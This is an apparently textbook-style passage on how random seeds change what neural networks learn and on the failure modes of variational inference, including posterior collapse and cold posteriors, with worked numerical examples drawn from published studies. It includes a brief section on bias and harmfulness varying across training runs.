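D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition by training a standard network, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the seed differed. They also took a larger network, BiT, already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular task) on ImageNet 30 times. These runs differed only in the seed and in how the program drew the starting values of the new weights. The stress tests used strongly degraded versions of the ImageNet test pictures, as well as ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent and the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

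| Test | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, mean | BiT, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The spread in ResNet-50's scores across runs was more than 20 times as wide on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A run's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on degraded ones. A larger network and more data did not remove the problem. BiT, which had both, was more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test, but its runs differed more when the contrast changed.

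McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a wider spread in a test of syntax. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On held-out sentence pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and on average two copies gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the pairs.

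A model can do well on such pairs by answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the copies on pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the copies scored between 0 and 66.2 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

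Guessing would give 50 per cent, so most copies leaned towards the shortcut, and the random choices in fine-tuning affected how far. On some other constructions, the copies' scores hardly varied. When the first sentence was passive, no copy scored above 4 per cent. The experiment doesn't show whether the copies share this tendency because of the examples, the pretrained weights or the pull of gradient noise towards certain minima. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation between copies to the many minima that are equally attractive to the training procedure.

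### How a tiny change grows

If the loss has a single valley, small differences between runs shrink toward zero. When the curvature is a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance between two runs by 1 − ηa, which is 0.9 when a = 1 and η = 0.1.

The model with two weights from the previous section behaves differently because its loss has two separate valleys. Its output w₁w₂ should be 1, which is possible with two positive weights or two negative ones. Between the valleys, near (0, 0), the loss curves downwards along the line w₁ = w₂, so each step multiplies a difference between two runs along that line by 1.1. Suppose both weights start at 10⁻¹⁰ in one run and at −10⁻¹⁰ in another. After 300 steps, the runs are practically at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both have zero loss and the same output, but in a large network, models in different valleys can give different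 answers on new inputs.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with every random choice fixed, then repeated the training with one starting weight changed by a single bit, the smallest change that the computer's number format allows. After one pass through the data, the two networks' accuracies were 25.74 and 25.56 per cent. After three passes they were 41.27 and 30.85 per cent. By the end of training they were close again, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent.

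Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks that differed only by a one-bit change, and pairs of the trained networks disagreed on an average of 10.6 per cent of the test pictures. When the starting weights, the data order and all other random choices varied together, the figure was 10.7 per cent. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all therefore produces nearly the full variation, and combining sources adds little. In a linear model, whose loss has a single valley, a one-bit change altered no predictions, but adding one hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back.

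A fixed seed may fail to reproduce a model because graphics processors often run software that adds numbers in a varying order for speed. Summers and Dinneen found in their experiments that the resulting tiny differences caused about as much variation as new starting weights did. They could switch this behaviour off, but doing so reduced speed by roughly 15 per cent. Even then, a fixed seed reproduces only one of the possible models, and another seed might produce a different one.

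The timing of the change matters too. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, slightly changed the copy's weights, and continued both runs with identical data and no further randomness. To test whether the runs had ended in separate valleys, they measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. A rise in the loss along this line is called a barrier. In the example with two weights, the midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5.

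Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led to a barrier between the runs. This sensitivity faded quickly, and later only larger changes separated them. The distance between the runs did not grow exponentially, so the constant factor of 1.1 in the small example describes at most the start of training. Pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

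These results seem to conflict with a finding by Summers and Dinneen. They kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the random choices vary, yet the final accuracies varied almost as much as before. However, their runs received new noise at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues made only one nudge. The studies also measured different things, and two models in the same valley can still disagree about borderline pictures. In some cases, models in different valleys do behave differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, which found that the copies that used syntax and those that relied on the shortcut lay in separate valleys.

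### How much of the spread is real

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) argues that most of the variation in ordinary test scores between seeds comes from which examples happen to be in the test set. Jordan trained an image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best seeds passed 95 per cent. If those seeds had produced better models, the models should also have scored higher on other images, so Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs with the highest scores on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

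The reason is that a run's errors on different pictures are almost independent. For example, 36.2 per cent of the runs classified one difficult picture correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. If success on one says nothing about success on the other, 21.97 per cent of runs should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did. A test score then behaves like the average of many coin tosses, with a different coin for each picture. If ε_i is the share of runs that get picture i wrong and n is the number of pictures, the variance of the score is

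(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

For these runs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. The observed variance is slightly larger than the predicted variance, and the difference measures how much the runs would vary on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of this variation at 0.033 points.

Some of this spread in scores is unavoidable if the runs are well calibrated as a group. This means that when a share q of the runs answers "yes" to each of a set of yes-or-no questions, "yes" is the right answer to a share q of those questions. A run then wrongly answers "yes" with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly answers "no" with the same probability, so the error rate is 2q(1 − q). The variance of the answer between runs is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. If errors on different questions are independent, the variance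 of the score on n questions is therefore the average error rate divided by 2n. An error rate of 5 per cent on 10,000 questions gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, even if every run is equally good.

This is a strong argument against training many models and keeping the one with the best test score. It probably also explains much of the variation in accuracy that Summers and Dinneen measured. But the models still disagree on individual pictures, which matters to someone who depends on the answer for one picture.

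Jordan's conclusion applies to test data that resemble the training data, and Jordan reports that it fails on other data. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test pictures, 0.179 points on ObjectNet, and 0.257 points on a collection of sketches. At that last level, any 50 runs would probably include two that differ by more than a point on sketches.

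Fine-tuning can also produce models that perform differently on data similar to their training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small paraphrase task. The standard deviation in true performance between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

The spread on unfamiliar data in the earlier experiments is too large for Jordan's explanation to account for. With only 100 test questions, independent errors can produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and a larger test lowers that limit. McCoy and colleagues found a standard deviation of 17 points on swapped sentences. D'Amour and colleagues made a similar check with their image networks and found that, on ordinary ImageNet pictures, seeds differed by about as much as randomly scattered errors would produce, as Jordan would expect. On ObjectNet, the seeds differed by more than such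 errors would produce.

A seed that works well on one kind of unfamiliar data need not work well on another. In Jordan's runs, accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to accuracy on ObjectNet. A developer therefore has to test a model under the conditions in which people will use it. D'Amour and colleagues ran such a test on ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The models differed only in their random starting weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of such photographs did not explain the difference.

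### Seeds and the abilities of language models

Pretraining a large language model many times is expensive, so most of the evidence on how seeds affect pretraining comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of openly available models, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that benchmark performance, internal representations and the course of training were largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

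Models trained with different random seeds can perform similarly overall and still show all-or-nothing differences in a particular skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many models on addition with different seeds and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low, so an average over seeds would describe few of the models.

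This finding bears on the debate about emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Suppose every run scores either 10 or 90, and the chance of scoring 90 is 20 per cent for small models, 50 per cent for medium ones and 80 per cent for large ones. The average score then rises steadily from 26 to 50 to 74, but a researcher who trains one model of each size might see 10, 10 and 90 and conclude that the ability appears only in large models. In the addition experiment, performance jumped with size for some seeds and rose smoothly for others.

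*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines when skills appear during training, using Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds per size. The average loss falls smoothly, but certain skills appear abruptly and at unpredictable times, when the model learns which earlier tokens to use for the task. A run that lacks a skill when training stops might therefore have acquired it with more training.

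These models are tiny by current standards. If the odds of success keep rising with size, large enough models will learn a skill like addition with almost any seed, and results will instead vary between seeds on tasks near the limit of what these larger models can do. Testing that prediction would require pretraining a large model many times.

### Whether safety varies with the seed

Stereotyping is one harmful trait that can vary with the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. The researchers then tested many professions, checking whether each model rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They compared the results with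 the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, so some relied much more on gender than others. The five pretraining runs also differed systematically, so the variation did not come from fine-tuning alone.

The evidence is thinner for current chat models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports fine-tuning models five times per setting, changing only the seed, and scoring how harmful their answers were. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but the size of the increase varied between runs. It varied most for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Part of that range probably comes from the random choice of tokens in the model's answers.

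*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of how models refuse requests had not compared separate runs of one training recipe. Cost is one obstacle to such comparisons. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a method for making models both safe and helpful, reports that retraining all seven of its models with several seeds was too expensive. It instead tested two trained models by generating five answers to each of 50 prompts. Harmlessness barely changed between answers, but this check measures variation within a trained model, and the paper acknowledges that it is no substitute for retraining.

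## Replacing a posterior with a simpler distribution

When many sets of weights fit the data about equally well, a program can average their predictions instead of choosing one set, weighting each prediction by the posterior probability of its set. For neural networks and many smaller models, nobody can calculate that posterior exactly. Variational inference replaces it with a distribution from a simpler family and then treats the replacement as if it were the posterior.

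The main alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves randomly through possible values of the unknowns and records the values it visits. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) explains that MCMC samples from the exact posterior if it runs for long enough, whereas variational inference is usually faster but can only find a distribution close to the posterior. That gap is a systematic shift, because extra computing time does not close it.

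### Inference as optimisation

Let z stand for the unknown quantities and x for the data. The posterior is p(z, x)/p(x), where p(z, x) is the prior probability of z times the probability of the data given z. A computer can usually compute p(z, x) for any particular z. The difficulty is computing p(x), the evidence, which is the sum of p(z, x) over every possible z. This is the same sum that was too long to compute in the diagnostic program example.

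The designer begins by choosing a family of simple distributions. The most common choice is the mean-field family, in which all the unknowns are independent of each other. The program then searches for the member q with the lowest KL(q, posterior). It can't compute this number, because the posterior contains the evidence, but a logarithm turns the division by p(x) into a subtraction:

KL(q, posterior) = log p(x) − ELBO(q)

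ELBO(q) = average over q of [ log p(z, x) − log q(z) ]

Because log p(x) is the same for every q, any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), which is why it is called the evidence lower bound.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a test is positive for 80 per cent of them and for 10 per cent of everyone else. For a patient with a positive test, p(z, x) is 0.08 with the condition and 0.09 without it. If q gives the condition a probability of 0.1, the ELBO is 0.1·log(0.08/0.1) + 0.9·log(0.09/0.9) = −2.09. At a probability of 0.5, it is −1.774. It peaks at −1.772 when the probability is 0.47, which is the exact posterior probability. This maximum equals the log evidence, log(0.17), but we can find it without calculating 0.17 first.

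The same quantity can be split in another way:

ELBO(q) = average over q of log p(x given z) − KL(q, prior)

The program therefore balances fit to the data against a penalty for moving away from the prior. Most of the failures below result from this trade-off.

### How the error depends on the question

*The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) analyses the best approximation to a Gaussian posterior by a distribution whose variables are independent. The approximation's means are exactly right, and each of its variances is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix. If the posterior has two variables, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, both diagonal entries are 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26, so the approximation gives each variable a variance of 0.19.

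That is also the variance of the first variable given the value of the second. KL(q, posterior) is large when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, so q has to fit inside the ridge. If the program could minimise KL(posterior, q) instead, q would have to cover the ridge, and each variance would be 1.

| Quantity | Exact variance | Lowest KL(q, posterior) | Lowest KL(posterior, q) |
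|---|---|---|---|
| Either variable | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Difference of the two | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

The approximation gives the sum a tenth of its correct variance, which is consistent with variational inference's reputation for overconfidence. However, it gives the difference nearly twice its correct variance, so it is too cautious there.

*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ratio of approximate to exact variance always averages 1 over the main axes of a bell-shaped posterior. In this example, the two ratios are 0.1 and 1.9.

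They also show that in linear regression with the usual kind of prior, the approximation overestimates uncertainty, on average, for inputs that resemble the training data. This happens because the data constrain the model most in the directions where they vary most, so the posterior is narrowest there.

The size of the error depends on the number of weights. Suppose each weight has a prior variance of 1, and all the data lie along one diagonal direction and reduce the exact variance in that direction to 0.01. With two weights, the independent approximation gives a variance of 0.02 in that direction. With 1,024 weights, it gives 0.91, which is nearly the prior variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that in the limit of many weights the variance does not fall at all.

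Someone who needs only a single best estimate may lose no accuracy by using the mean-field approximation. The means are exact in these examples, and *Statistical Inference in Mean-Field Variational Bayes* (2019) shows that, in a class of models with hidden variables, mean-field point estimates are essentially as accurate as maximum likelihood estimates when samples are large. The approximation could still mislead someone who needs to know how far to trust the estimate.

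When a posterior has two peaks, the approximation can also get the mean wrong. For example, a posterior might have 70 per cent of its probability in a bell curve around 4 and 30 per cent in a bell curve around −4, both with variance 1. A single bell curve placed on the larger peak has a KL divergence of −log(0.7) = 0.36 from the posterior. One that covers both peaks, with the correct overall mean of 1.6 and variance of 14.4, has a divergence of about 2.1, because it puts much of its probability in the empty space between them. The best single bell curve therefore covers only the larger peak, with a mean of 4 and a variance of about 1.

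A program that starts its search near −4 will probably stay there, with a divergence of 1.2, because it would have to pass through worse approximations to reach the better peak. Different starting points can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same data, so results vary from run to run as well as being shifted.

### Latent variables and neurons that go unused

Besides distorting variances, the approximation can make whole parts of some models stop having any effect. A well-known case occurs in variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress data and generate more of it. The encoder network turns an input x into a simple distribution q over a short list of hidden numbers z, called latent variables. The decoder network turns a draw of z into a distribution over inputs. Training adjusts both networks to raise the ELBO.

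In posterior collapse, the encoder outputs the prior for every input. The penalty KL(q, prior) is then zero, z carries no information about x, and the decoder works without it. The model may still generate good data, which is enough if that is all the designer wants, but z can't serve as a summary of the input.

Researchers have attributed posterior collapse to both the objective and the approximation, and small examples show that either can cause it. Suppose the decoder outputs w·z plus noise with a fixed variance of 1, where z has a standard normal prior. The model's outputs then have a variance of w² + 1. If the data have a variance of 0.8, the best choice is w = 0, which makes z irrelevant. The collapse happens because the noise variance is fixed too high. The posterior is also normal, so the encoder can match it exactly, and training on the exact log evidence would also give w = 0. If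 the data had a variance of 3, the best w² would be 2 and the model would still use z.

Now suppose two powerful decoders give every input the same probability, so their exact log evidence is equal. One ignores z, and the other uses it in a way that always gives the posterior over z two equal, widely separated peaks. An encoder limited to a single bell curve can cover only one peak, so the ELBO is log(2) ≈ 0.69 lower per input for the decoder that uses z. Maximizing the ELBO therefore favors the decoder that ignores z, but only because of the approximation, and a more flexible encoder would remove the difference.

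An engineer can therefore investigate the cause by retraining with a more accurate approximation. If z still goes unused, the cause is probably the model or its settings. A poor encoder early in training can also result in a decoder that works without z, an example of parameters adapting to a flawed inference routine.

A similar loss occurs in Bayesian neural networks, where the unknowns are the network's weights. Trippe and Turner (2018) observed that mean-field training "overprunes" these networks, meaning that many weights return to their prior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) proves an extreme version for networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. In the best mean-field approximation, at most one neuron has weights with nonzero averages, and none does if the layer is wide enough.

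A case with a single input shows why. Suppose there are 100 observations with a noise variance of 1, the inputs have a mean square of 1, and the best-fitting slope is 0.5. In a very wide network, the exact posterior predicts a slope of 0.495. Each neuron contributes its input weight times its output weight. If the two weights are independent, the average of this product is the product of their averages, so a neuron can affect the average slope only if both weights have nonzero averages. The prior gives each output weight a variance of 1/M, where M is the number of neurons, so the penalty for moving an output weight's average a given distance from zero grows as the network gets wider.

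With 2,500 neurons, a slope of 0.5 adds at least 25 to the KL penalty but improves the fit by only 12.5. No smaller slope improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so at this width and above, the best approximation predicts a slope of zero. If each neuron's two weights could be correlated, the same average slope would add only about 0.125 to the penalty, because every neuron could contribute a tiny amount.

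Zhang and Randrianarisoa cite a 2022 theorem by Coker and colleagues showing that, in some nonlinear networks too, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior as the width grows. Engineers who use variational methods on large networks often avoid this by multiplying the KL penalty by a number T below 1. Zhang and Randrianarisoa calculate how fast T must shrink as the network widens, and find that no schedule of the form T = τ/M^c, where M is the width and τ and c are constants, recovers both the correct mean and the correct variance.

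If T shrinks like 1/√M, a suitable τ gives the correct mean, but the variance stays at its prior value. In the example, the variance of the prediction at an input of 1 would be 1 instead of the exact 0.0099. If T shrinks like 1/M, a suitable τ gives the correct variance, but the mean becomes the ordinary least-squares prediction, as if there were no prior. With 100 observations, this only changes the slope from 0.495 to 0.5. With one observation and the same least-squares slope, the exact slope would be 0.25, but the tempered approximation would still give 0.5.

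### Uncertainty between clusters of data

If the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, many curves can pass through both, so a good posterior should be uncertain in the gap. Foong and colleagues reported in 2019 and 2020 that mean-field approximations can leave out much of this "in-between" uncertainty.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output zero up to a threshold and rise linearly beyond it. When the weights are independent, the variances of the units' contributions add up and can't cancel. A unit whose uncertain slope adds variance in the gap between two clusters of data usually adds even more at one of the clusters, which lies further from the unit's threshold. A network that is confident at both clusters therefore can't be very uncertain between them. In the exact posterior, the weights are correlated,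 so the units' errors can cancel at the clusters without cancelling in the gap.

Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, replies that this restriction applies only to shallow networks. Deeper networks multiply weights together, and products that share a factor can be correlated even when the weights are independent. For example, let v have mean 0 and variance 1, and w₁ and w₂ have mean 3 and variance 1, all independent. Then w₁v and w₂v each have a variance of 10 and a covariance of 9, so their correlation is 0.9. Farquhar proves that a mean-field network with a few sufficiently wide layers can represent essentially any distribution over predictions. In an experiment, a three-layer network showed substantial uncertainty in the gap, unlike a single-layer network, but less than an accurate MCMC method did.

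The proof shows that good approximations exist, but training may not find them, because a worse approximation may have a higher ELBO. Coker and colleagues prove that, in the wide networks their theorem covers, the approximation with the highest ELBO ends up making predictions that don't depend on the data.

Errors can also come from the optimiser. With a million independent weights of variance 1, nearly every random draw lies almost exactly 1,000 from the mean, and Farquhar finds that this makes the gradient estimates in variational training very noisy. Drawing from a modified distribution that puts more samples near the mean reduced the noise.

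### Cold posteriors

So far the exact posterior has served as the standard of correctness. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) questioned that standard in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature. Setting T to 1 gives the ordinary posterior, while a lower T gives a "cold" posterior that is more concentrated on the best-fitting weights, as if the program had counted every observation 1/T times and narrowed the prior.

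The weights were sampled with a version of MCMC that calculates gradients on small batches and deliberately adds noise, rather than treating ordinary gradient noise as a sampler. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average prediction of 27 networks sampled at temperature T = 1 was worse than that of a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Predictions improved markedly below T = 0.1, and the advantage lasted down to T = 0.0001. On IMDB, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

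If the model and the prior are right, the exact posterior should give the best predictions on average, so something had to be wrong with the sampling, the model or the prior. Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a more accurate kind of MCMC, on tiny networks and artificial data for which T = 1 is optimal by construction. The two methods agreed, and both did best at T = 1. On the real data, changing the batch size did not remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because networks drawn from it tended to assign almost every photograph to the same few classes, but adjusting the prior's width didn't help.

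In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) then ran HMC on networks of practical size, with gradients from the full training set. They spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were more accurate than those of a single trained network or an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. Using the code from Wenzel and colleagues, they traced the cold-posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which is training on randomly shifted and flipped copies of the pictures. These copies carry extra information that the posterior formula does not count, and a lower temperature can partly make up for that omission.

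This does not settle the matter for the film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues found the effect with a model that used no augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues found T = 1 best. The difference may not come from the sampler alone, because Izmailov and colleagues used a prior with a variance of 1/40, while Wenzel and colleagues used one with a variance of 1.

HMC isn't exact on this scale either. Izmailov and colleagues compared three chains run from different starting points. By a standard measure, the chains agreed well on about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some individual weights clearly had different distributions in different chains, so the predictions may be more trustworthy than the weights. On artificially corrupted pictures, HMC did worse than all the methods in the comparison that needed less computation, and under heavy corruption even a single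 ordinary network beat it. The closer approximation to the posterior therefore gave worse predictions on unfamiliar data, though cooling improved them.

Other explanations concern the model. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual priors assume far more labelling mistakes than carefully checked datasets such as CIFAR contain. A lower temperature expresses more trust in the labels. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) holds that an advantage for T < 1 should not be surprising, since the models are known to be wrong, but Wenzel and colleagues consider part of its argument mistaken. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong model produces the effect only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning it does not fit the training data closely enough.

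Odgers and colleagues add a cause that requires no fault in the model. The mean-field approximation overestimates the variance on inputs like the training data, and cooling shrinks it. In the earlier example with 1,024 weights, a temperature of about 0.011 would give the right variance in the direction of the data. With two weights, the right temperature is about 0.5 in that direction but about 50 at right angles to it, where the approximation greatly underestimates the variance. In their tests on real regression data, the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones, so no single temperature corrects the approximation for both.

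This explanation can't account for the original finding, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use a mean-field approximation. The effect probably has several causes, and it remained an open question in work from 2025 and 2026. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures are associated with better performance when Bayesian networks learn to play simple video games, in a test with 50 seeds. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists in some models after data augmentation is removed.

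### Checking an approximation

An engineer can't judge how good an approximation is from the ELBO alone, because the gap between the ELBO and the log evidence is unknown. Even when the gap is small, the approximation can be poor. Margossian and Saul consider variables that all have the same correlation with each other. As the number of variables grows, the KL divergence per variable shrinks to zero, but with a correlation of 0.9, every variance in the approximation is still ten times too small.

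Simulation-based calibration tests the inference program on problems with known answers. The engineer draws a value of the unknown from the prior, simulates data from that value, runs the approximate inference on the data, and draws samples from the approximate posterior, for example 99 of them. The true value's rank is the number of samples that fall below it. With exact inference, every rank from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many repetitions.

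If the posterior always has the shape of the ridge above, the ranks for either variable pile up at both ends, because a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value only 61 per cent of the time. For the difference between the variables, the ranks bunch in the middle, and the nominal 95 per cent interval contains the true value more than 99 per cent of the time. The engineer therefore has to run the test on the quantity of interest.

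An inference program that ignores the data and returns the prior passes this test perfectly, since the true value and the samples then come from the same distribution. This failure occurs in wide mean-field networks. One remedy is to rank a quantity that depends on the data, such as the probability each value gives to the simulated observations, which tends to be higher for the true value than for samples from the prior. The test also requires a lot of computation because it repeats the inference hundreds of times, and it doesn't check whether the model suits the real data.

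Importance weights test the approximation on the real dataset. The program draws values of z from q and calculates the weight p(z, x)/q(z) for each. If q is the exact posterior, every weight equals the evidence, p(x). If q is too narrow, a few draws in its outer regions get very large weights. Statisticians measure how common such weights are with a number k, defined so that the chance of a weight above W falls like W^(−1/k) for large W. A common rule treats k above 0.7 as a warning. For the ridge with correlation 0.9, k is 0.9, so the check would detect the problem. It would also detect an approximation that returns the prior, provided the data are informative, because the weights would vary with how well each draw fits the data.

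This check can miss a peak that the approximation left out. In the two-peaked example, nearly every draw from the bell curve around 4 has a weight of 0.7 times the evidence, so the weights look almost perfectly even. The chance that any of 1,000 draws lands beyond the midpoint between the peaks is only about 3 per cent. Simulation-based calibration would detect the missing peak if such posteriors are common in the simulated data, because the true value would often lie near that peak. Restarting the search from different points may also reveal it.

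Importance weights have the opposite weakness in large models, where small errors in many parameters can make the weights very uneven. If an approximation makes the variance of each of 1,000 independent parameters 10 per cent too large, the effective sample size is only about 1.6 per cent of the number of draws. With millions of parameters, the check is nearly useless. Izmailov and colleagues instead compared the predictions of methods that need less computation with those from their long HMC runs. Ensembles of separately trained networks, which many people do not regard as Bayesian, came closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference did.

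## Training a model through an approximate inference routine

The checks just described compare an approximation with the exact answer for a fixed model. In many systems, the inference routine also runs during training, and its output determines how the parameters change. The parameters then adjust to the routine's errors, which is one way posterior collapse arises in variational autoencoders.

Training needs inference because of the form of the gradient. Suppose a model gives x a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of features, such as whether two neighbouring pixels match, and θ is a list of weights. The gradient of the average log-probability of the data is

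(average of φ in the data) − (average of φ under the model)

The first average takes one pass over the data. The second is a sum over every possible x, which is usually too long to compute, so the program estimates it with an approximate routine.

Take a model with one parameter, θ, whose exact mean is also θ. The data have a mean of 4, so training with exact inference would settle at θ = 4. If the routine returns 0.8θ instead of θ, each training step is

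θ ← θ + η(4 − 0.8θ)

and θ stops changing at 5. Anyone who predicts with the same routine gets 0.8 × 5 = 4, which is right. Anyone who switches to exact inference without retraining gets 5. The parameter is wrong in every run, and more data doesn't correct it.

### When the errors cancel

In the example, the two errors cancel for the average case. Most predictions also use evidence about a particular case. Suppose this evidence raises θ by δ, so that the correct answer is 4 + δ. With the trained parameter, the routine returns 0.8(5 + δ) = 4 + 0.8δ, an error of 0.2δ. With the true parameter, it returns 3.2 + 0.8δ. If δ is 1, the errors are 0.2 and 1, so the trained parameter predicts better. If δ is −4, the errors are 0.8 and 0, so the true parameter predicts better.

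*Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) analyses this effect in Markov random fields, which are networks where linked variables depend on each other. A common inference routine for them is belief propagation, which repeatedly passes messages along the links until the messages stop changing. Each message summarises which values are likely for one variable, given the messages that have reached it. The result is exact if the network has no loops, but in a network with loops the same evidence can travel round and be counted more than once.

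Wainwright used a variant, tree-reweighted belief propagation, whose output is the gradient of a convex function B(θ). Training therefore maximises

(data average)·θ − B(θ)

which has a single peak, where the routine's output equals the data average. In the one-parameter example, B(θ) is 0.4θ² and the peak of 4θ − 0.4θ² is at 5. Exact inference would give 4θ − 0.5θ², with its peak at 4. Here it is possible to write down exactly what the approximate training optimises.

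Wainwright analyzed the task of recovering a clean signal from a noisy observation. If the observation is pure noise, the best prediction depends only on the averages in the training data. The inference routine returns those averages exactly when applied to the "wrong" fitted model, but generally not when applied to the true model. If the observation is almost free of noise, the prediction follows the observation and inference hardly matters. For noise levels between these extremes, Wainwright proved a limit on the loss, assuming the routine is stable, meaning that a small change in the evidence produces at most a proportionally small change in the output.

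In a test on a grid of 64 variables, a signal parameter ran from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect observation. The wrong model predicted better than the true model for parameter values up to about 0.40. Above that, the true model was only slightly better.

Using the same routine for training and prediction is not enough to make the errors cancel, because the approach can fail with ordinary belief propagation. When the links were weak, its squared error was less than 1 per cent above that of the best possible prediction, and it did slightly better than the reweighted version. When the links were strong, the increase reached 50 per cent in some tests, and the method could do worse than a model with no links. Wainwright connects the larger errors with the appearance of several different answers on which the messages can settle.

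### When no parameters work

A routine may be unable to return the right answer no matter what the parameters are. In the one-parameter example, a routine whose output never exceeded 3 could not match a data mean of 4, so θ would grow forever. Kulesza and Pereira showed in *Structured Learning with Approximate Inference* (2007) that training can fail similarly even if the routine has an accuracy guarantee.

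Their example has three variables arranged in a triangle. The first can take the label A or B, the second B or C, and the third C or A. Each pair shares one possible label, but only one pair can match at a time. The input gives each pair a number, which the model multiplies by a learned weight. A labelling's score is the resulting value for the pair that matches. The correct labelling always matches the pair with the largest input number.

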